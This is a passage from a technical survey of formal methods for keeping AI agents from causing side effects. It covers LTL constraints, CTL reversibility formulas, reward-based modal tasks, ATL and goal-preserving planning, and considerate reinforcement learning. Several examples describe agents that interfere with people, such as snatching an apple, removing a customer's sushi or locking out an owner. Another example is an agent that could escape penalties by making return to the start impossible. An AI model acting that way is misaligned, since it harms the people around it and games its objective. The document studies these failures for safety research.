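The conjunction can also become very long. A sentence with $k$ variables has $n^k$ instances in a world of $n$ objects. In a flat with 100 objects, "$x$ is intact" has 100 instances, "$x$ is on $y$" has 10,000, and "$x$ is between $y$ and $z$" has a million. Many conjuncts are trivially true because the facts they protect are false at the start. If each object rests on at most one other, no more than 100 instances of "$x$ is on $y$" are true at the start. But a designer who also wants to prevent objects from ending up on things they weren't on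 at the start must protect the negations, and at least 9,900 of those are true.

Software can often avoid this expansion. Weld and Etzioni's planner compares an effect with the constraint as written, variables included, so the $O(ec)$ bound does not depend on the number of objects. If the starting state is known, all the `dont-disturb` constraints reduce to a single condition to avoid, "some protected fact is false". Steinmetz and colleagues study this kind of condition, and a two-state automaton can detect it. If the starting state is not known, the automaton must record which of $N$ protected facts were true at time 0, and there are $2^N$ possibilities.

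### Facts missing from the list

The number of objects matters less than the number of kinds of fact, because the designer has to think of each kind. An LTL formula gives the same verdict on any two traces that agree on the propositions it mentions. The proof works up from the smallest parts of the formula:

1. A single proposition in the formula has the same truth value at each time on both traces, by assumption.
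2. If two formulas have the same truth values at each time on both traces, then so do their combinations with "not", "and", "or" and "implies".
3. Whether $X\varphi$, $F\varphi$, $G\varphi$ or $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ is true at a given time depends only on when $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are true, so these also agree.

Suppose the designer lists only the door, so that the specification is $F\,\mathit{delivered} \land (\mathit{door} \to G\,\mathit{door})$. If the robot could take the short route without breaking the vase, the resulting trace would differ from the actual one only in *vase*, so both traces satisfy the specification. A planner that prefers short plans will therefore choose the short route and break the vase. Amodei and colleagues' point about indifference applies here, and rearranging the temporal operators cannot change that while the formula omits *vase*.

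The pothole case shows how easily a list can miss something. A designer might write `restore`(*clear*(*x*)), where $x$ is any stretch of road. The robot must then remove the steamroller and the tar, but it must clean up the oil only if the description of its actions records that spilled oil makes the road no longer clear. Weld and Etzioni's planner does not work out indirect effects, so every action description has to list each fact that changes. For example, the description of moving a block off another must separately state that the lower block is now clear. If a description omits a change, the planner cannot detect it, even when the fact is on the list.

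Krakovna and colleagues accept that predefined features can be enough for an agent in a narrow range of environments, but they object that listing them often takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to more complex and varied environments. A designer could instead protect everything in the vocabulary except some named changes. This would protect forgotten facts that are in the vocabulary but not facts outside it, which is a problem for environments that nobody can fully describe in advance. It would also protect the apple unless the designer remembered to exempt it.

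### Changes that other people make

The robot can satisfy $\mathit{apple} \to G\,\mathit{apple}$ only by stopping the person from eating the apple, for instance by snatching it away. Since `dont-disturb` overrides the goal, the robot would have to do this even if it then couldn't deliver the parcel. Consistency is also no longer guaranteed, because doing nothing no longer satisfies every constraint.

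Weld and Etzioni avoid this result by assuming that the agent is the sole cause of change. Their planner would leave the person alone even without that assumption, because it checks only the effects of the robot's own actions, and the robot does not eat the apple. But the formal definition and its LTL translation refer only to states of the world. The two tests can therefore give different answers when a person is in the room, though they give the same answer when the robot is alone. The planner's test would also miss the damage if the robot left a glass at the edge of a table and a cat knocked it off, because none of the robot's actions broke the glass.

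Tidiness creates the same problem. Weld and Etzioni do not want an agent to clean up after others, so they compare the final state with the state in which the agent received its order. This comparison excludes any mess made earlier, but not changes made while the agent works. If someone shuts the door during the delivery because the room is cold, `restore`(*door*) requires the robot to open it again. *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns*, an I-Connect007 article that quotes Weld, gives a more drastic example in which a robot that must do whatever is necessary to keep the house from getting messy might lock out the cat or the owner.

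Krakovna and colleagues observed this kind of interference in learning agents. In their sushi environment, the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the conveyor belt. An agent with no penalty for side effects performed well, but when they penalised differences from the starting state, the agent took the customer's food off the belt. The result shows that a learning agent can find this behaviour without anyone suggesting it, but not how often it would occur elsewhere, because the environment is tiny and they built it to expose the behaviour. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain why planning researchers could overlook the problem. Classical planning assumes there are no other actors, so keeping the world as close as possible to its starting state, for instance by minimising the number of changed facts,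 does not look naive.

Sometimes people want an agent to intervene. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself, and they consider the message "Do you really want to delete all your files?" a primitive form of vigilance. They suggest giving each constraint an extra argument that specifies whose actions the constraint covers. With *self*, the agent is responsible only for its own changes. With *Sam*, it also cleans up after Sam and tries to prevent his safety violations, and with *everyone* it does so for all agents. Expressing this in LTL would require a vocabulary that records who caused each change.

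They also list reasons to be wary of vigilance, which they expect users to find extremely annoying. The agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it may undo changes they want or start tidying before they have finished. An agent with incomplete information might also spend all its time looking for possible dangers instead of doing useful work.

### Changes the task requires

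If `dont-disturb` protects whole eggs, the cooking robot must refuse to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general criterion for side effects.

The exemption in `restore` covers only facts that logically contradict the goal. "There is an omelette" does not logically contradict "these eggs are whole", because only knowledge of cooking connects the two. So the cook violates `restore` as defined, even though the planner abandons the cleanup goal and serves the omelette.

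A designer could try to widen the exemption by using a planner to check, for each fact $c$, whether any plan reaches the goal while keeping $c$ true throughout, and dropping $c$ from the list if none does. This would exempt the eggs, but it fails for the room in which every path breaks one of two vases. For each vase, some plan reaches the goal and keeps it intact, so both facts stay on the list, and no plan that reaches the goal can satisfy both.

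Weld and Etzioni reply that the cook should not waste eggs. They propose a third constraint, `min-consume`, which requires the agent to use as little as possible of each resource marked as valuable, and they call an agent that does so thrifty. They had no efficient way to enforce it, because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the thriftiest. LTL has a related difficulty. A formula can set a fixed limit, such as at most three eggs, but the trace of a three-egg plan doesn't show whether three is the minimum, because another plan might need only two.

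They end with open questions, including whether these constraints are the right way to represent harm and how to make trade-offs without the demanding methods of decision theory. They think the most important question is how to relax the assumptions that the world is static and the agent has complete information. Their own softbot already operated outside those assumptions. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) describes a working prototype that had to gather information as it went, because no program could know the contents of every machine on the network. The paper still lists safety among the most pressing research challenges for such agents.

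## Branching-time logic and reversible actions

Weld and Etzioni's constraints treat the vase and the door differently only because the designer puts the vase under `dont-disturb` and the door under `restore`. The designer does this because nobody can mend the vase, but anyone can reopen the door. LTL cannot express this fact about the environment, because its formulas describe only what happens on a trace, and a formula that says somebody *could* open the door has to refer to paths that nobody takes.

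### Quantifying over paths

Branching-time logics treat the future as a tree in which each moment may lead to several continuations. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Emerson and Clarke proposed in 1982, is one of the most widely used. It extends an earlier branching-time logic by adding the "until" operator, as Emerson and Halpern (1985) explain in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*.

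The tree comes from unwinding the transition system. Its root is the starting state, the root's children are the states that can come next, and so on forever. Two path quantifiers describe the tree from any state in it:

- $A\varphi$: every path from this state satisfies $\varphi$.
- $E\varphi$: at least one path from this state satisfies $\varphi$.

In the lecture course *Temporal Logic*, Könighofer (2023) gives the example of a robot that moves between marked locations. $AG\,\neg x$ means that the robot never visits location X, while $EG\,\neg x$ means only that it can avoid X forever.

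In CTL, every temporal operator directly follows a path quantifier, as in $AG$, $EF$ or $EX$. A CTL formula is therefore true or false of a state, rather than of a path as in LTL. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, defined a larger language, CTL\*, that allows any combination of quantifiers and operators. It contains both CTL and LTL, with each LTL formula written in CTL\* with a single $A$ in front and no other quantifier.

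CTL cannot express everything that LTL can. Pichon-Pharabod gives the example $FG\,p$, which is the form that `restore` takes in LTL. The obvious translation, $AF\,AG\,p$, is too strong. Suppose a robot may wait beside an open door indefinitely or shut the door once, after which it must reopen the door and leave it open. On every path the door eventually stays open forever, so $A\,FG\,\mathit{door}$ is true. But if the robot waits forever, it never reaches a state from which the door is certain to stay open, because it could still shut the door. So $AF\,AG\,\mathit{door}$ is false.

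Emerson and Halpern were responding to Leslie Lamport, who had concluded that linear time was preferable for reasoning about concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. They agreed that linear logics are generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because the aim is to show that a property holds on all paths. But they argued that some specifications must include a statement that an alternative path exists. Specifications of reversibility require this kind of statement.

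### The formula for reversibility

The standard formula is $AG\,EF\,p$, which means that whatever happens, $p$ can still become true. $EF\,p$ is true in a state if some path from that state leads to one where $p$ holds, and $AG$ requires $EF\,p$ to be true in every state the system can reach.

Software can check the formula by searching backwards:

1. Collect all states in which $p$ is true.
2. Add every state that has an edge into the collection, and repeat until there is nothing to add. The collection now contains exactly the states where $EF\,p$ is true.
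3. Check whether every state reachable from the start is in the collection.

In the delivery example, anyone can reopen a shut door, so we add an edge from every state with a shut door to the same state with the door open. For $p = \mathit{door}$, the search begins with the open-door states and adds all the shut-door states in the first round, so $AG\,EF\,\mathit{door}$ is true. For $p = \mathit{vase}$, the search begins with the intact-vase states and adds nothing, because no edge leads from a broken vase to an intact one. The short route reaches a broken-vase state at time 1, so $AG\,EF\,\mathit{vase}$ is false.

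If nobody can reverse the loss of a fact $p$, $AG\,EF\,p$ is equivalent to $AG\,p$, because $EF\,p$ fails as soon as $p$ does. If somebody can always reverse the loss, the formula permits the loss. The designer can therefore write the same formula for the vase and the door, and the transition system determines how strict the formula is in each case.

Requiring that each fact can be restored separately is weaker than requiring that all of them can be restored together. Suppose two lamps are lit and the robot breaks one bulb, with no spare in the house. The robot can still light either lamp by moving the remaining bulb, so $AG\,EF\,\mathit{lamp}_1$ and $AG\,EF\,\mathit{lamp}_2$ are both true. But the two lamps can never be lit together again, so $AG\,EF(\mathit{lamp}_1 \land \mathit{lamp}_2)$ is false. The strictest version requires that the whole starting state stay reachable.

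### Why LTL cannot express it

Emerson and Halpern proved that no LTL formula expresses $EF\,p$, and their argument also applies to $AG\,EF\,p$. An example system has two states, $s_1$, where $p$ is false, and $s_2$, where $p$ is true. From $s_1$, the system may stay or move to $s_2$, where it remains forever.

1. $AG\,EF\,p$ is true at $s_1$, because $p$ is one step away from $s_1$ and already true in $s_2$.
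2. Suppose that some LTL formula $\varphi$ were equivalent to $AG\,EF\,p$. Then every trace from $s_1$ would satisfy $\varphi$, including the one in which the system stays in $s_1$ forever.
3. Now delete $s_2$. The only trace left is the one that stays in $s_1$, and it satisfies $\varphi$. So the smaller system satisfies $\varphi$.
4. But $p$ can never become true in the smaller system, so $AG\,EF\,p$ is false there. No such $\varphi$ exists.

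The proof uses only one feature of LTL, that a system satisfies a formula when all its traces do. It therefore shows that no trace property captures reversibility, including the properties that LTL cannot express. So Alpern and Schneider's division of trace properties into a safety part and a liveness part does not apply to reversibility.

Even the complete set of traces may not determine whether $AG\,EF\,p$ is true. Suppose two rooms each have a locked door, and the only proposition is *door*, which is true when the door is open. In the first room the key is fixed to the wall, and at each step the robot may wait or open the door for good. The second room is the same, except that at the first step the robot may also drop the key down a drain, after which the door stays shut. Both rooms produce the same traces, in which the door is either shut forever or shut for one or more steps and then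 open forever. But $AG\,EF\,\mathit{door}$ is true only in the first room. Pichon-Pharabod mentions a standard pair of tea and coffee machines that CTL can distinguish but LTL cannot, again because their branching structures differ.

The example also shows an advantage over listing facts in LTL. The formula mentions only the door, yet it rules out dropping the key, because losing the key removes every path to an open door. The formula protects an unlisted fact whenever a listed fact depends on it. However, the model's states must still distinguish having the key from having lost it. The formula also doesn't protect an unlisted vase that nothing else depends on.

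### The policy's paths and the environment's paths

So far, the quantifiers have ranged over all paths in the environment, so the result doesn't depend on what the robot does. $AG\,EF\,\mathit{vase}$ is false even for a robot that always takes the long route, because the short route exists.

The alternative is to evaluate the formula on the closed loop, which contains only the paths that the robot's policy can produce. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, there is only one path, so "some path" and "every path" mean the same thing and $AG\,EF\,p$ reduces to $GF\,p$. On a trace whose last label repeats forever, $GF\,p$ requires only that $p$ be true in the last state. A formula meant to require that somebody can reopen the door therefore requires that the door be open at the end, as `restore` already does.

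In *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, Baral and Zhao (2004) encountered a similar problem with goals. In their example, one action available at the start leads to a dead end and another may eventually lead to $p$. The second action makes $EF\,p$ true at the start, even if the agent's policy is to go straight to the dead end. $AF\,p$ is too strict, because it is false if other available actions might not lead to $p$, even when the agent's policy is certain to reach it.

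Their remedy is to use two pairs of quantifiers. $A$ and $E$ range over all paths in the environment, whether the agent or something else causes the changes. $A_\pi$ and $E_\pi$ range over the paths that the agent's policy $\pi$ can produce. In this notation, reversibility is

$$A_\pi G\,EF\,p.$$

In words, wherever the policy may lead, the environment still contains a path to $p$. The table compares the three versions:

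| Formula | Quantifiers range over | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $AG\,EF\,\mathit{door}$ | environment | true | true | true |
| $AG\,EF\,\mathit{vase}$ | environment | false | false | false |
| $A_\pi G\,E_\pi F\,\mathit{door}$ | closed loop | true | false | true |
| $A_\pi G\,E_\pi F\,\mathit{vase}$ | closed loop | false | true | true |
| $A_\pi G\,EF\,\mathit{door}$ | both | true | true | true |
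| $A_\pi G\,EF\,\mathit{vase}$ | both | false | true | true |
| $A_\pi G\,EF\,\mathit{apple}$ | both | false | false | false |

Only the mixed version rejects the short route for breaking the vase and also accepts the middle route, where somebody can reopen the door.

Pistore and Traverso (2001), in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-deterministic Domains*, gave a planning algorithm for environments in which an action may have several outcomes. A goal can impose some requirements on every execution of the plan and others on only some executions. They proved the algorithm correct and complete and reported that it was effective in experiments. Pistore and Traverso (2002), in *Planning with a Language for Extended Goals*, proposed a new language for goals such as "try to achieve this whenever possible". Baral and Zhao showed that the language's basic goal "try to reach $p$"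 amounts to $A_\pi G\,E_\pi F\,p$. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the closed loop has many paths, and this formula is useful again because it requires the policy never to lose its chance of reaching $p$.

### Reversible by luck or by choice

The formula $EF\,p$ requires only one path that reaches $p$, however unlikely that path is. If the robot breaks the handle as it shuts the door, so that only a strong gust of wind can open it, $EF\,\mathit{door}$ is still true, even though nobody can rely on the wind.

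*Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies* (Baral and Zhao, 2006) proves that separate path quantifiers cannot express whether an agent is doing its best to reach a goal. The proof compares two environments, each with a state where $p$ is false and a state where it is true. In both, the agent can wait or try a risky action that may or may not lead to $p$. The first environment also has an action that is certain to lead to $p$, so an agent that takes the risky action is doing its best only in the second. The edges between the states are the same in both environments, so any formula built from $A$, $E$, $A_\pi$ and $E_\pi$ is either true of this agent in both or false in both.

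They therefore added quantifiers over policies. Writing $E_P$ for "there is a policy such that", the formula $E_P\,A_\pi F\,p$ means that some policy guarantees $p$, where $A_\pi$ now refers to that new policy. In one of their examples, a robot must reach a destination $q$ while always keeping a guaranteed way to reach a recharging station $p$:

$$A_\pi\big((E_P\,A_\pi F\,p)\;U\;q\big).$$

The same construction gives a stricter form of reversibility, $A_\pi G\,(E_P\,A_\pi F\,p)$. The door with the broken handle does not satisfy it, but a door with a working handle does.

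Requiring success on every possible path may be too strict for a handle that sometimes sticks, because every pull could fail. The formula $E_P\,A_\pi G\,E_\pi F\,p$ instead requires a policy under which $p$ always remains reachable. If each pull works half the time, the probability that ten pulls in a row all fail is about one in a thousand. CTL does not distinguish this probability from that of a once-in-a-century gust, but a variant called probabilistic CTL can require a minimum probability of reaching $p$.

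$E_P$ also assumes a single agent, so it describes what the robot could guarantee. Whether the person in the office could open the door is a separate question about that person's abilities.

### Reversibility as a reward

Many agents learn from rewards instead of following formulas. The usual kind, a Markovian reward, is a number that depends only on the current state and action, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted total. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked whether such a reward can express an instruction like "you should always be able to return to the start state". They call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. CTL can express many modal statements, but LTL cannot.

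A modal task can be represented by a reward $R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$, where $\tau$ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, an agent might receive 1 for reaching its goal and −1 whenever it enters a state from which it can't return to the start. For any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal one. A modal task is called "vacuous" if one ordinary reward does this in every environment. For all other modal tasks, different environments can require different ordinary rewards.

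The first half of the proof inserts the known $\tau$ into $R^{\Diamond}$, and the second half follows from the definition of "vacuous". An example shows why the result matters. Two buildings are identical except that in the second, a shut door locks forever. One policy shuts the door and stops, and another leaves it open and stops. Each policy passes through the same states and actions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward ranks the two policies the same way in both. But if the task is to keep the start state reachable, the policies are equally good in the first building, and the one that leaves the door open is better in the second.

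The same argument applies to any objective computed from the agent's path alone. That includes the LTL objectives in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which rank policies by the expected truth value of a formula.

Skalse and Abate argue that matching the task in one environment is not enough, because a designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, and learning is meant to handle environments that nobody has described. This objection is weaker when a complete model exists, because the backward search can then produce the list. Skalse and Abate also suggest that modal instructions may make agents more robust. An agent told to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe keeps some distance from danger, which helps if its training simulation understates the risks.

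One learning method, proposed without an implementation, has the agent learn its main task while estimating how well it could do at a second task, returning to the start. The method multiplies the agent's ordinary reward by a number that is near 1 when return is easy and 0 when it is impossible. If the ordinary reward includes penalties, multiplying by 0 cancels them, so the agent could escape a penalty by making return impossible. The estimates are also guaranteed to become accurate only if the agent keeps trying every action, including those that break vases, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in an office.

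### Where reversibility and harm differ

$EF\,p$ sets no limit on the time or resources needed to reverse a change. A robot that blocks a fire exit but could still clear it satisfies $A_\pi G\,EF\,\mathit{clear}$, whether it blocks the exit for ten minutes or ten years. The designer can limit the time needed to reverse the change. For example, $A_\pi G(\mathit{clear} \lor EX\,\mathit{clear})$ requires that the exit always be either clear or possible to clear in one step. But this does not limit how long the exit stays blocked, so the robot could still be blocking it during a fire, and people could die.

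A more complete model can make the formula weaker. If the model includes a shop that sells identical vases, *vase* can become true again after the vase breaks, so the short route satisfies the formula even though somebody has to pay for a replacement. The designer could add a proposition that distinguishes the original vase from its copies. But a vocabulary that detailed may also include propositions about carpet wear or the time, and protecting all of them would forbid changes that nobody minds.

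Tasks often require irreversible changes. In the delivery example, nobody carries the parcel back, so $A_\pi G\,EF\,\neg\mathit{delivered}$ is false on all three routes. An agent also cannot unsend an email that its user asked it to send. The designer has to exempt such changes, and deciding which ones the task requires is as hard as it was in the example of the cook and the eggs.

The formula also doesn't require anyone to reverse anything. A robot could satisfy it while leaving every drawer in the office open for the people who work there to close. Baral and Zhao discuss a goal that demands more of the agent, $A_\pi G(EF\,p \to E_\pi F\,p)$, which requires the agent's own policy to have a chance of bringing about $p$ wherever $p$ is still possible. For *door*, the middle route doesn't satisfy this goal unless the robot may reopen the door. For *vase*, the short route does satisfy it, because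 once the vase is broken nothing can make *vase* true again and the formula requires nothing more. A designer who wants both tidiness and an intact vase therefore needs this goal or `restore` in addition to $A_\pi G\,EF\,p$.

Like `dont-disturb`, the formula treats the eaten apple as a violation by the robot. Eating the apple is irreversible, so $A_\pi G\,EF\,\mathit{apple}$ is false on every route. The formula depends only on what is possible after the robot has acted, not on whether the apple would have been gone anyway. Krakovna and colleagues include that comparison in their measure, relative reachability.

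## Preserving what other agents can do

The reversibility formula $AG\,EF\,p$ requires that somebody could undo a change, but not that the people affected could. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can take the object down again, but a shorter person can no longer use it. If the object is a cup and *cup* means "the cup is on the table", $EF\,\mathit{cup}$ stays true because the robot could fetch the cup, even if the robot has gone to work on another floor and will never come back.

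Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, two penalties for learning agents, have the same weakness because they measure what the acting agent itself could still reach or achieve.

### Saying who can bring something about

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in a 2002 article, has an operator that names agents. As *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) explains, $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\gamma$ means that the agents in group $A$ have a strategy that makes $\gamma$ true no matter what the other agents do. "Agent $i$ can bring about $g$" is therefore written $\langle\!\langle i \rangle\!\rangle F g$.

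With the cup on the high shelf, $\langle\!\langle \mathit{robot} \rangle\!\rangle F\,\mathit{cup}$ is true and $\langle\!\langle \mathit{person} \rangle\!\rangle F\,\mathit{cup}$ is false. $EF\,\mathit{cup}$ does not capture this difference because it pools everyone's abilities. If the group contains every agent, nobody is left to interfere, so the operator requires only that some path satisfies the formula.

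The condition "no matter what the other agents do" is hard to satisfy. In an office where the robot could block the exit, $\langle\!\langle \mathit{person} \rangle\!\rangle F\,\mathit{outside}$ is false from the start, however well the robot behaves, because the operator covers every possible robot behaviour, including blocking the exit forever. To judge what the robot actually did, a designer can instead evaluate the formula after the robot has finished, in a model where it stands still.

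### Changed facts, broken plans and lost goals

Klassen and colleagues use a set-up of this kind. The acting agent carries out its whole plan, and then one other agent gets a turn, like roommates who cook one after another in a shared kitchen. Agent $i$ can achieve $g$ from a state if some sequence of $i$'s own actions leads from there to a state where $g$ is true. They define three kinds of side effect:

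- A fluent side effect is a fact whose truth value differs between the start and the end of the plan, although the goal did not ask for the change. ("Fluent" is the planners' word for a fact that can change.)
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could achieve some goal from the starting state but cannot achieve it from the end state.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of pursuing a goal would have worked from the starting state but fails from the end state.

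Every goal side effect implies policy side effects, because if an agent can no longer reach a goal, the policies that used to reach it now fail. A policy side effect does not always imply a goal side effect, since an agent whose policy fails may find another way to reach the goal.

In the delivery example, suppose the person in the office may later want to put flowers in the vase or walk straight out through the open door.

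| Number of | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent side effects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy side effects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal side effects, if the person can open doors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal side effects, if the person cannot open doors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike counting changed facts, counting the goals that other agents can no longer achieve distinguishes the broken vase from the shut door. It does not need a designer to sort facts into `dont-disturb` and `restore`, and the result depends on who is in the office. The table leaves out the apple because in this set-up nobody else acts until the robot has finished. If the person may want to eat the apple afterwards, taking it away from her is a goal side effect, and `dont-disturb` could lead the robot to do this.

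A designer lists pairs of goals and agents in a set $H$ and gives each pair a weight $w$. If $s_\pi$ is the state in which the plan $\pi$ ends, the plan's score is

$$\sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ cannot achieve } g \text{ from } s_\pi\,],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A goal-preserving plan is one that reaches the robot's own goal with the lowest possible score. The weights can express importance, or the probability that a given agent will want a given goal next. In the second case, a goal-preserving plan maximises the chance that the next agent can do what it wants. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, suggest that such probabilities could come from experience, since library visitors, for example, are likely to want to check out a book.

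### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

Their main example is a grid where a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil makes all three goals unreachable.

The truck can clean up to three cells, but saving all three goals would take four. It can let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, but then the beaver can't reach the wood. Alternatively, it can let the beaver reach both the tree and the wood, which leaves the raccoon unable to reach the fountain. With equal weights, both plans score 1, even though the second saves none of the raccoon's goals.

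The plans differ in policy side effects. If the truck saves the tree and the fountain, the raccoon has to take a different path than it planned, so two of the animals' three original plans fail. If the truck saves the tree and the wood, only the raccoon's plan fails.

### Testing other agents' goals inside an ordinary planner

Klassen and colleagues translate each problem so that an existing planner can solve it by minimising the total cost of actions. The translation adds bookkeeping actions that the planner must take after the robot reaches its goal, and assigns a cost to those that record damage.

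For fluent side effects, the planner must mark every fact that the goal doesn't mention as checked. Marking a fact adds no penalty if the fact has its starting value and a penalty of 1 otherwise, so the plan with the lowest total penalty changes the fewest of these facts.

For policy side effects, the translation works backwards through the other agent's plan. To end up in the corridor by walking through the door, the person must be standing at the door and the door must be open. Repeating this for each earlier action gives a list of conditions, one for each point from which the rest of the plan would still succeed. A tick carries no penalty if the end state meets any of these conditions. The middle route leaves the door shut, so its end state meets none of them and the planner incurs the penalty.

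Goal side effects take more work, because the planner has to find out whether the other agent has any way at all of reaching its goal:

1. When the robot has reached its own goal, the action `clone` stores a copy of every fact's truth value.
2. For one of the pairs in $H$, the action `reset` restores the stored state and hands control to that agent.
3. The planner looks for actions by that agent that reach its goal. If it finds some, it ticks off the pair for free. Otherwise it pays the pair's weight.
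4. The planner repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next pair.

Without `reset`, the beaver's trip would change the world the raccoon starts its turn in. The preliminary version kept a separate copy of the whole state for each possible goal, while `clone` needs only one copy.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the translation is correct. A plan for the translated problem costs at least as much as the score of the robot's part of the plan, because the planner can accept the penalty for a goal it failed to reach but can't mark an unreachable goal as reached. Conversely, the planner can extend any plan for the robot into a translated plan whose cost equals the robot plan's score. The lowest-cost translated plan therefore begins with a goal-preserving plan.

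### What the experiments found

Tests of the translations used the wildlife grid and adapted versions of three competition domains: one in which aircraft carry passengers, one in which robots paint floor tiles that no robot can then stand on, and one in which hoists store crates. The table gives the number of lost goals and the planning time in seconds for ordinary planning, planning that changes the fewest facts, and goal-preserving planning.

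| Problem | Goals in $H$ | Lost, ordinary | Lost, fewest changes | Lost, goal-preserving | Time, ordinary | Time, goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 56.4 |
| floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 97.2 |
| storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.2 |
| zeno-a | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 23.3 |

Planning to change fewer facts is an unreliable way to protect other agents. In the wildlife grid, it reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 but saved none of the animals' goals. In floortile-a, it reduced the number from 6 to 2 but caused the loss of a goal that ordinary planning had preserved. Painting a single tile can be enough to shut a robot in.

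The evidence that goal-preserving planning helps is positive but limited. Ordinary planning lost a goal in only five of the twelve problems, and two of those five are copies of storage-c with irrelevant objects added. The researchers also wrote the other agents' goals by hand, as Klassen and colleagues note in their paper on learned planning models. The researchers present the experiments as a proof of concept and say that the number of side effects depends heavily on the details of each domain.

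Every method that avoids side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. The exact ratios for goal-preserving plans are less informative because those problems needed a different planner. Irrelevant objects also slow the translation. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in storage-c, the time needed to write out the translated problem rose from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds, because their program lists every possible action separately.

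### The requirement as a formula

Let *done* mean that the robot has reached its goal and stopped. The requirement that the robot's policy $\pi$ lose no goal in $H$ is then

$$A_\pi\Big(\neg\mathit{done}\;\,U\;\big(\mathit{done} \land \bigwedge_{(g,i)\in H} \langle\!\langle i\rangle\!\rangle F g\big)\Big).$$

The formula means that when the robot is first done, every agent in $H$ can still achieve its goal. If the person can open doors, the formula is false for the short route and true for the other two.

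In the wildlife grid, no plan satisfies the formula, because the truck cannot clean four cells. The formula is false whether a plan loses one goal or all three, so a planner that treats it as a strict requirement would leave the truck where it is. Klassen and colleagues avoid this by minimising the score.

A designer could weaken the formula to "at least two of the three goals survive", which is a disjunction of the three possible pairs. Written this way, "at least 10 of 20" needs 184,756 combinations. The designer also has to know the best achievable number in advance, as with `min-consume` and the eggs.

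Richer logics only partly solve this. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) notes that ATL can state that a group can keep a system safe, but not how much energy this takes or how much reward it brings. The paper adds thresholds on long-run averages, but the designer still has to choose their values.

Like $EF$, the formula also sets no limit on time or effort, so a person who has to fetch a ladder from the basement to reach the cup has not lost the goal. Probabilistic ATL, which *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses with time limits, can express a stricter demand:

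$$\langle i \rangle P_{\ge 0.9}[F_{\le 5}\, g]$$

This means that agent $i$ has a strategy that reaches $g$ within five steps with probability at least 0.9.

### Learning to be considerate

Rewards handle such partial losses more naturally. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

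$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Each value function $V$ gives the total reward that some other agent can expect from $s'$ onwards, $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much the other agents count, and $\alpha_1$ sets how much the agent's own reward counts.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen that two agents use in turn. For comparison, they trained one agent with no extra reward and another, modelled on a method by Krakovna's group, that considers only what it could do itself if it had the next task. Each cell gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next one, with ∞ meaning the next agent cannot finish.

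| Extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Others' future tasks | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The salt column repeats the high-shelf example. A tall agent that imagines itself as the next cook may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. In the peanut column, the next cook has an allergy. The agent that thinks only of itself cleans the kitchen but does not disinfect it, so the next cook cannot work there. The researchers designed the four cases to show such differences, so the table shows what the method can do but not how often it matters.

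This reward can lead the agent to help others as well as avoid harming them. In the cookies column, the agent preheats the oven for the next cook, which saves her two steps. If a designer wants only to prevent harm, the reward can use the lower of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, the value of the starting state, so that improvements add no reward. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), the agent instead compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step.

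A higher caring coefficient does not always help. In a crafting game with a single key to the factory, an agent with $\alpha_2 = 0$ leaves with the key. At a slightly higher value, it returns the key and loses almost no reward. At still higher values, it carries materials for the next agent and loses so much reward that the average reward of the two falls.

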